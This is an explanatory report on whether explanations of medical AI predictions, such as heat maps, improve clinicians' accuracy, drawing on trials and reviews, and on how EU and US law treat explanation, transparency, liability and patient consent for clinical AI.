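A loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake in every nine judgements, or one for every three patients. Most of the extra mistakes were diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have. The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the loss, and even this could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may therefore have had a moderate benefit, but they are unlikely to have recovered most of the loss.

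The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had made this fault easy to see with heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, in these patients. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected participants to notice that the model was using the wrong part of the image and to stop relying on its predictions.

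The explanations may not have helped because a doctor who sees a map over the bones still has to realise that the model is looking at bone, that bone density is a sign of age, and that the model is using age as a substitute for evidence of infection. About two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to look for this. Radiologists might have read the maps better. The study was an online survey, and an editorial published with it warned that time pressure in hospitals would probably make automation bias worse.

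One of the main reasons for showing clinicians heat maps is to provide a safeguard, but the results are strong evidence against relying on them for that. The results apply less to explanations of predictions based on patient records, because a chart that listed "age over 80" as the main reason for a pneumonia prediction would have been much easier to question.

The trial also showed no sign that heat maps made clinicians follow the biased predictions more. If anything, accuracy was slightly higher with a heat map for both kinds of model. A hospital's model might perform like the standard one for some patients and like the biased one for the rest. Using the trial's averages, predictions alone would then improve accuracy only if the model performed like the standard one for at least 80% of patients, because a gain of 2.9 percentage points for 80% of patients is about equal to a loss of 11.3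 points for the other 20%. With heat maps, the threshold would be 67%. The difference between the thresholds may be due to chance, but both are high, and a hospital that had not validated its model would not know whether the model met either.

A smaller experiment with specialists also found no clear benefit. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose genetic syndromes from photographs of children's faces. Each geneticist diagnosed 18 photographs, first without help and then with a network's predictions. Thirteen also received a saliency map and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to each prediction. The researchers chose photographs so that the network misdiagnosed a third of them.

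| Net gain in correct diagnoses per 100 | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| When the network was wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |

With groups of 18 and 13, these differences could easily be due to chance. The explanations may have affected the geneticists' confidence. When the network was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale in the group with explanations and by 0.06 in the other. Doubting wrong advice is the right response and might lead a doctor in practice to order a genetic test, but in the experiment it did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

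### Dermatologists and an eye tracker

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) reported a better result for explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They used a network trained on dermatologists' annotations to recognise the features that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The network explained each prediction by naming the features it had found and marking where they were. In the first phase, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 close-up images with the predictions alone. In the second, they diagnosed the same images with the explanations as well.

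Their average accuracy, weighted so that melanomas and moles counted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but it amounts to only about half an image more classified correctly per dermatologist.

The main weakness is that all the dermatologists saw the explanations on their second look at each image, when some would probably have corrected a few mistakes anyway. The study can't separate this effect from the effect of the explanations. The comparison would have been fair if one group had seen the predictions alone both times, or if half the dermatologists had seen the explanations first.

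The eye tracking measured how the dermatologists looked at the screen, so it did not depend on their own reports of trust. Their eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complicated, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as greater mental effort. Disagreement therefore seems to make dermatologists look harder, as a hospital would want, but that does not guarantee a better decision.

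The 20 dermatologists who got worse also show why explanations shouldn't be judged by averages alone. With so few images, many individual changes must have been due to chance, but some may reflect real differences in how clinicians respond. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied this variation with a prototype-based model that estimates the age of a pregnancy from images. They measured appropriate reliance as well as trust and performance. A hospital could use a similar test to find out which staff an explanation helps.

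### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians can miss more correct diagnoses by relying too little on AI than by relying too much, though over-reliance gets most of the attention in this debate. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports a trial that tested both. In the trial, 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees each read 50 scans of patients who might have bleeding inside the skull. They read the scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans.

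*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier account of what appears to be the same trial. It reports that participants read the scans in three separate sessions, in random order. Any benefit from seeing a scan again should therefore have been spread across the three conditions, which avoids the main weakness of the eye-tracking study.

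Rejecting right advice did more damage overall than following wrong advice. Part of the reason may be that right advice was more common. With right advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on 10, a reader who mishandled 10% of each kind would make four mistakes by rejecting right advice and one by following wrong advice. The finding would probably reverse if the AI were wrong often enough.

The marked scans reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with accurate, marked advice. If readers had been right about 80% of scans without help, this would raise their accuracy to about 88%. But the odds ratio compares marked advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also covers only cases where the AI was right, so it does not show whether marks made wrong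 advice more convincing.

The marks may have helped more than Jabbour's heat maps because a doctor can look at the marked spot and check whether it is a bleed. Like the marks in the Swedish mammography trial, they show where to look but do not explain how the network reached its prediction. Checking takes time, however, and reading with accurate, marked advice was only 1.8 seconds faster per scan than reading without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

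### Why two reviews reached different conclusions

Two reviews published in 2026 seem to differ on how often explanations help. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 studies measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance. Five (38%) found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. The review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues found gains in 23 of 34 studies (68%).

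The choice of comparison group accounts for some of the difference. Jackson and colleagues examined the effect of adding an explanation to AI advice. Ud Din and colleagues also accepted studies that compared clinicians with and without an explainable system, and the clinicians without it might have had no AI at all. In such a study, the measured benefit of the explanation includes the benefit of the prediction. In one study in the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The total gain was 6 percentage points, of which the maps added only 0.8.

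The reviews also had different rules for including studies. Jackson and colleagues included studies of any medical task that measured an effect on clinicians' attitudes, actions or performance. Ud Din and colleagues included only imaging studies in which clinicians evaluated the explanations. That evaluation could be a questionnaire on which clinicians rated heat maps with nothing to compare them to. Only 12 of their 51 studies appeared in journals written mainly for practising clinicians, and many of the others were probably by researchers testing their own methods.

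Sample size may matter even more. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants and excluded 222 papers at the final stage for having fewer. Ud Din and colleagues set no minimum, but they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They rated only eight of their 51 studies as low risk.

Results from the eye-tracking study illustrate how misleading small samples can be. They imply that individual dermatologists' changes in accuracy had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If explanations had no effect, the chance of seeing an average gain of at least 2.8 points would be less than 1% with 76 dermatologists but about 20% with eight. If researchers were also more likely to publish gains than losses, a review that included many small studies would find that explanations usually help, even if they had no effect.

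The stricter review is therefore the better guide, but counting studies is a crude way to combine their results. A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one, and a large trial counts no more than a small experiment. Jabbour's trial is one of the six counted as finding no effect, although accuracy was slightly higher with explanations.

Some of the five positive results are also weaker than they look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have improved accuracy. In two others, explanations made clinicians more likely to err when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy rose because the AI was right more often than wrong. At least three of the five results could therefore reflect persuasion,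 as in the calculation where both rates rose by 10 points.

Some evidence also suggests that explanations improve clinicians' judgement. In two studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the system, as they should. But overall, the effects on trust were as mixed as the effects on performance. Of ten studies, four found that explanations increased trust or similar attitudes, three found a decrease and three found no effect.

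Clinicians' experience also matters. Experts generally trusted AI less than beginners did and were less likely to follow wrong advice. This makes sense if experts are often right without help, because they have less to gain from the AI and more to lose. In one study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. This fits the dermatology experiments of Xu and colleagues, in which written explanations misled members of the public more than they misled physicians.

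### Whether the form of the explanation matters

Supporters of explanation could reply that most of these experiments used poor explanations, and that clinicians would do better with clearer ones. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians decided which blood products to prescribe before operations. Explanations in a clinician-friendly format led to higher acceptance of the advice, more trust and better usability ratings than raw SHAP plots did.

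This is good evidence that SHAP plots are a poor way to communicate with surgeons. But a merely persuasive explanation would also increase acceptance and trust. To know whether the friendlier format improved prescriptions, we would need to know how often surgeons accepted wrong advice with each format.

Barbu and colleagues also cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a weak substitute for watching what clinicians do. The study found both over-reliance and under-reliance at the extremes of trust.

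In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a language model's suggested diagnoses for radiology cases, with explanations in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and helped physicians rely on the model more appropriately. Lists of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use such lists every day. This may be because step-by-step reasoning gives doctors specific claims to check against the scan, while a list mostly shows that the model evaluated alternatives.

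Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better ratings in several studies. Feature attributions such as heat maps were more often associated with better ratings alone. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations of individual predictions increased accuracy and agreement with the AI more than general information about the model did. However, neither of the two studies that compared different explanations of individual predictions found a difference in accuracy. The evidence for any one format is limited, and much of the imaging evidence comes from small studies.

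Another idea is to show clinicians the separate pieces of advice behind a combined prediction. For example, a system might base its sepsis alarm on both blood tests and nurses' notes, and a doctor could be more cautious if the two conflicted. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of split advice in an experiment with 240 people recruited online. They judged the prices of used cars, so the results are only suggestive for medicine.

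The AI assessed each car from its photographs and from its specifications, then combined the two assessments. Participants followed the combined advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree made little difference. Showing the separate assessments therefore made the AI more persuasive without helping people find its mistakes.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right, which made it easy to see that people were treating it as proof. In a hospital, a diagnosis supported by both the blood tests and the notes would often be more reliable than one supported by only one. Doctors would sometimes be right to give weight to such agreement, and the hospital could measure how much weight it deserved.

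Written explanations in the same experiment did improve accuracy, seemingly by making participants more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, which helps when the advice is right 75% of the time. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

The timing of advice may matter as much as its format, but the evidence conflicts. In the dermatology experiments, physicians who saw the AI's advice first were more likely to be misled by its mistakes. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians and AI together did better when the advice came first. Early advice probably makes clinicians more likely to follow it, so both results are possible if the AIs differed in accuracy. When an AI's accuracy is in doubt, requiring doctors to record their own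 diagnosis before seeing its advice is a reasonable precaution, although it takes extra time and may lead them to reject some good advice.

### How little research has measured in real care

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical care, and only one followed how clinicians' use of AI changed over time. Thirty-six concerned diagnosis, and twelve used simulated AI, in which researchers wrote or controlled the advice. None of the 45 gave clinicians feedback on how well the system performed.

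These gaps matter because people learn from experience. A doctor who has seen ten false sepsis alarms in a week will treat the eleventh differently from one who first sees the system in an online survey. Experience could correct over-reliance on a poor model, or cause doctors to ignore a good one whose alarms are usually false because sepsis is rare. Doctors who pay attention to explanations in an experiment may also stop reading them after a month on the ward.

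The clinical trials that Jackson and colleagues cite suggest that under-reliance may be common in practice. In these trials, including one on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children, clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. A survey about imaginary or past patients would tend to miss this problem, because clinicians face no consequences for accepting the advice.

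The gap in evidence is even larger for AI used with portable imaging, such as hand-held ultrasound. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher et al., 2026) reviewed 20 studies that tested these systems where staff would use them, such as in clinics and emergency departments. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and two gave explanations to users. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or whether the explanations influenced their decisions, and none measured patient outcomes.

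To settle the question, a trial would randomly assign clinicians to see either predictions alone or predictions with explanations, and then follow their patients. It would have to be large, because the likely effect is small. If explanations raised the share of correct diagnoses from 75.9% to 77.4%, as in Jabbour's results for the standard model, a trial would need about 12,500 diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if some clinicians are consistently better than others. The Swedish mammography trial was about four times that size, so such a trial is feasible. Detecting an effect on deaths would probably take far more patients, since most diagnostic mistakes are not fatal.

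## What regulators and courts require

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires medical AI to use interpretable models. Both require companies to document and test most software that diagnoses patients or reads their scans. The duty to explain individual predictions is much narrower. In the EU, it mainly applies to decisions made by software alone. In the US, a company can sometimes avoid regulation by showing clinicians the basis for its software's advice.

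### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter for health data. The person has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

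Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those words create a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that they do. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

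An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose its formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and a year of scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check the result. The CJEU instead held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or an account of every step would not meet this requirement, because few people could understand it. The company had to give an explanation even if the calculation was complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

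That is essentially a counterfactual explanation, so an organisation could comply while keeping its black box. But the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so a surrogate model that matched the black box's outputs by using different inputs would arguably fail. The ruling therefore comes closer to requiring faithfulness than interpretability. The CJEU also expected people to be able to understand which of their data the company had used, which a single counterfactual would not show.

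Companies cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling their model a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person asking may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a company claimed a trade secret.

The main limitation for medicine is that this right covers only automated decisions. It normally does not apply if a doctor weighs a prediction against other evidence and then decides. But the boundary is uncertain. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the CJEU's earlier SCHUFA ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. A court might reason similarly about a hospital whose staff follow nearly every alarm.

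### The AI Act and medical devices

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to explanation.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any technical features that help explain its output. A doctor could interpret a predicted 38% risk of sepsis appropriately by knowing how often such predictions come true for similar patients, without knowing how the model calculated it. Article 13 is therefore more plausibly a requirement for good documentation than a ban on black boxes, although the wording is open to dispute.

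Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, and both interpretable and black-box models can meet its conditions. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, watch for automation bias, interpret its output with whatever tools are available, and override it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. But it applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but not medical devices in general. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation when AI is used to triage her in an emergency, but not when it is used to help diagnose cancer.

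The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind makers of medical devices. They were due to apply to devices in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. For the uses listed in the annex, the new date is 2 December 2027. The EU cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were, so it is doubtful whether a patient could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

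A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling that system afterwards without meeting these duties, provided it does not significantly change the design. This exemption may be less useful for AI than for other products, because developers often retrain their models, and a court or regulator could regard a major retraining as a significant change.

The duties could also be narrowed before they take effect. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing device law already gives equal protection, and allows it to limit duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14 in those areas. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Device law requires manufacturers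 to show through a clinical evaluation that their products are safe and perform as intended, but it doesn't require an interpretable model.

### The American test for decision-support software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
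2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on them.

Software that explains too little to meet the fourth criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and the company has to meet the FDA's rules for devices. Software that reads scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device however well it explains its results.

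Yoon and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the law does not specify whether independent review requires a full understanding of the model or only a partial one. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), supports the second reading. The FDA recommends that companies identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language its general method, training data and validation results. It also recommends showing clinicians relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software", and a company can follow them without publishing its model.

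One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail it expects from developers. A program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the labelling states its purpose and intended users. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because clinicians cannot see what information it takes from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendations. To fill the last gap, developers would have to provide something close to a feature attribution. But the FDA bases its conclusion on all three gaps, and its guidance is not binding.

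The FDA has also said little about how a company should prove that clinicians can review the basis for the advice. In a town hall on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that the agency had no specific recommendations on what usability testing might show this. The official also said that software built on a large language model could meet the fourth criterion if it enabled independent review. Linking each recommendation to a clinical guideline that a doctor can check would probably help more than showing the model's chain of thought.

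In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine learning products that do count as devices. The regulators recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic when that information is available. The principles are voluntary, and the qualification about logic allows black-box models. FDA authorisation is also limited evidence of benefit, since few authorised AI devices have been tested in clinical trials.

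### Disclosure in health record software

A separate American rule covers predictive tools supplied with electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products.

Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called "source attributes" by ONC. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how well it performs and how its developer validated it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The disclosures describe the tool as a whole and do not explain the prediction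 for any individual patient.

This requirement will soon end under ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

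Disclosure alone may not have changed what hospitals did. Many healthcare organisations were still using Epic's discredited first sepsis model about eight months after the requirement took effect. But that is a short time to replace a clinical system, and the disclosures could have helped hospitals choosing a new one. Removing the disclosures is a loss for supporters of clinical validation as well as supporters of explanation, because a hospital will have to negotiate with its supplier for validation results that the supplier previously had to provide.

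### A sepsis alert under both systems

Suppose a company sells the software that estimated the 67-year-old man's risk of sepsis in the next twelve hours at 38% and sounded an alarm.

| In December 2026 | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Not required | Not required |
| Explanation of the man's prediction | Required only if the decision is automated | Not required |
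| Documentation and testing | Required by device law, with AI Act duties from August 2028 | Required by FDA device rules, with disclosures in certified record software until 27 December |

The US FDA's examples of medical devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. Adding a SHAP chart to the alert would not change this, because the FDA assumes that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. By contrast, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's longer-term risk of heart disease from a few familiar measurements, if the software meets the other criteria.

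The company might try to avoid device regulation by removing the alarm and showing the risk score on a screen that doctors check on their morning round. FDA officials have said that neither use in acute care nor a forecast of harm within 24 hours automatically makes software a device. But the company would have to make the difficult argument that a doctor who reads a twelve-hour forecast of sepsis has time to examine the reasons for it.

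In the EU, the alert is also a medical device, and an outside body would normally have to assess it before sale. From August 2028, the company would have to tell hospitals how accurate the alert is and design it so that staff can override it. If the company had sold the same version before then, it could keep selling it without meeting these duties.

The man would have few rights to an explanation. Article 86 would not cover the alert unless the company sold it for triaging emergency patients. The GDPR would not entitle him to an explanation if the doctor on call examined him and decided whether to give antibiotics, but he could probably demand one if the hospital's software ordered them automatically. The hospital might tell him which of his measurements the software had used, and that the alert would not have gone off if his pulse had been 92 instead of 104.

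Even without that right, he could ask to see his data and have mistakes corrected. If someone had typed his white cell count into the wrong field, correcting it could be more useful to him than an explanation of the model. But the correction would come far too late to affect that night's treatment, so in practice he would depend on the doctor noticing the mistake.

### Liability and consent

When AI advice harms a patient, a court may have to decide whether the doctor, hospital or software company is responsible. Yoon and colleagues describe an American case from 2018 in which a doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that decision-support software had recommended. The combination was medically inappropriate for the patient, and she died. A medical expert testified that the doctor should have acted as a "learned intermediary", someone who uses professional judgement to protect patients from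 a harmful product. The court ruled for the doctor and the company without a full trial, because the expert did not know enough about programming. An appeals court overturned that ruling.

The case shows how a dispute about a medical decision can turn into a dispute about software. It is unsettled how the learned intermediary doctrine would apply if nobody could follow the model's calculations. Yoon and colleagues also think the Cures Act shifts responsibility to clinicians, because a company faces less scrutiny if it lets clinicians review its software's reasons, while the clinicians become more accountable for following bad advice. This would be fair if reviewing the reasons usually let clinicians catch mistakes, but the heat maps in Jabbour's trial restored little of the accuracy lost to biased advice. The FDA's recommended disclosures contain more than a heat map, so they might work better,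 but the agency has not required companies to show that they do.

EU law is moving towards holding manufacturers liable. A 2024 directive on product liability, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The injured person still has to show that a defect is likely. A company that sells a black-box model may therefore find it harder to avoid liability on the grounds that nobody can explain the model's mistake.

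The debate about consent concerns what patients should know before they accept treatment. In the *Michigan Law Review* note *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) imagines a woman whose doctor tells her that an MRI scan found no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer. Rodriguez argues that current American law would not have required anyone to tell her.

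Rodriguez proposes a rule based on *Canterbury v. Spence*, an American case that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already consider it relevant to a patient's choice that another surgeon will operate, a trainee will take part or an outside firm will read a scan. Rodriguez thinks the same should apply when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Doctors would have to acknowledge the AI's role but not explain its calculations, and patients would not gain a veto over the AI or a right to care without it.

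This proposal is practical because a doctor can comply whether or not anyone understands the model. But it is hard to decide when AI is a meaningful participant. In the Swedish mammography trial, the software determined whether one radiologist or two would read each woman's images. A hospital might call that a way of organising work, but a woman whose only radiologist missed her cancer would probably consider the software a meaningful participant in her care. Disclosure also does little to help patients judge the AI's advice. A patient who learned that AI had read her scan would still need to know how accurate it was for people like her before deciding whether to seek a second opinion.

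Rudin proposed two mandates: a ban on black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well, and a duty to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. No regulator appears to have adopted either. The reporting duty would fit easily into existing paperwork. ONC could have added one line for it to its source attributes, but it is abolishing them. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk devices to justify their main design choices in their technical documentation, and an assessor could ask why a company had not used a simpler model, though the company would not have to publish its answer.
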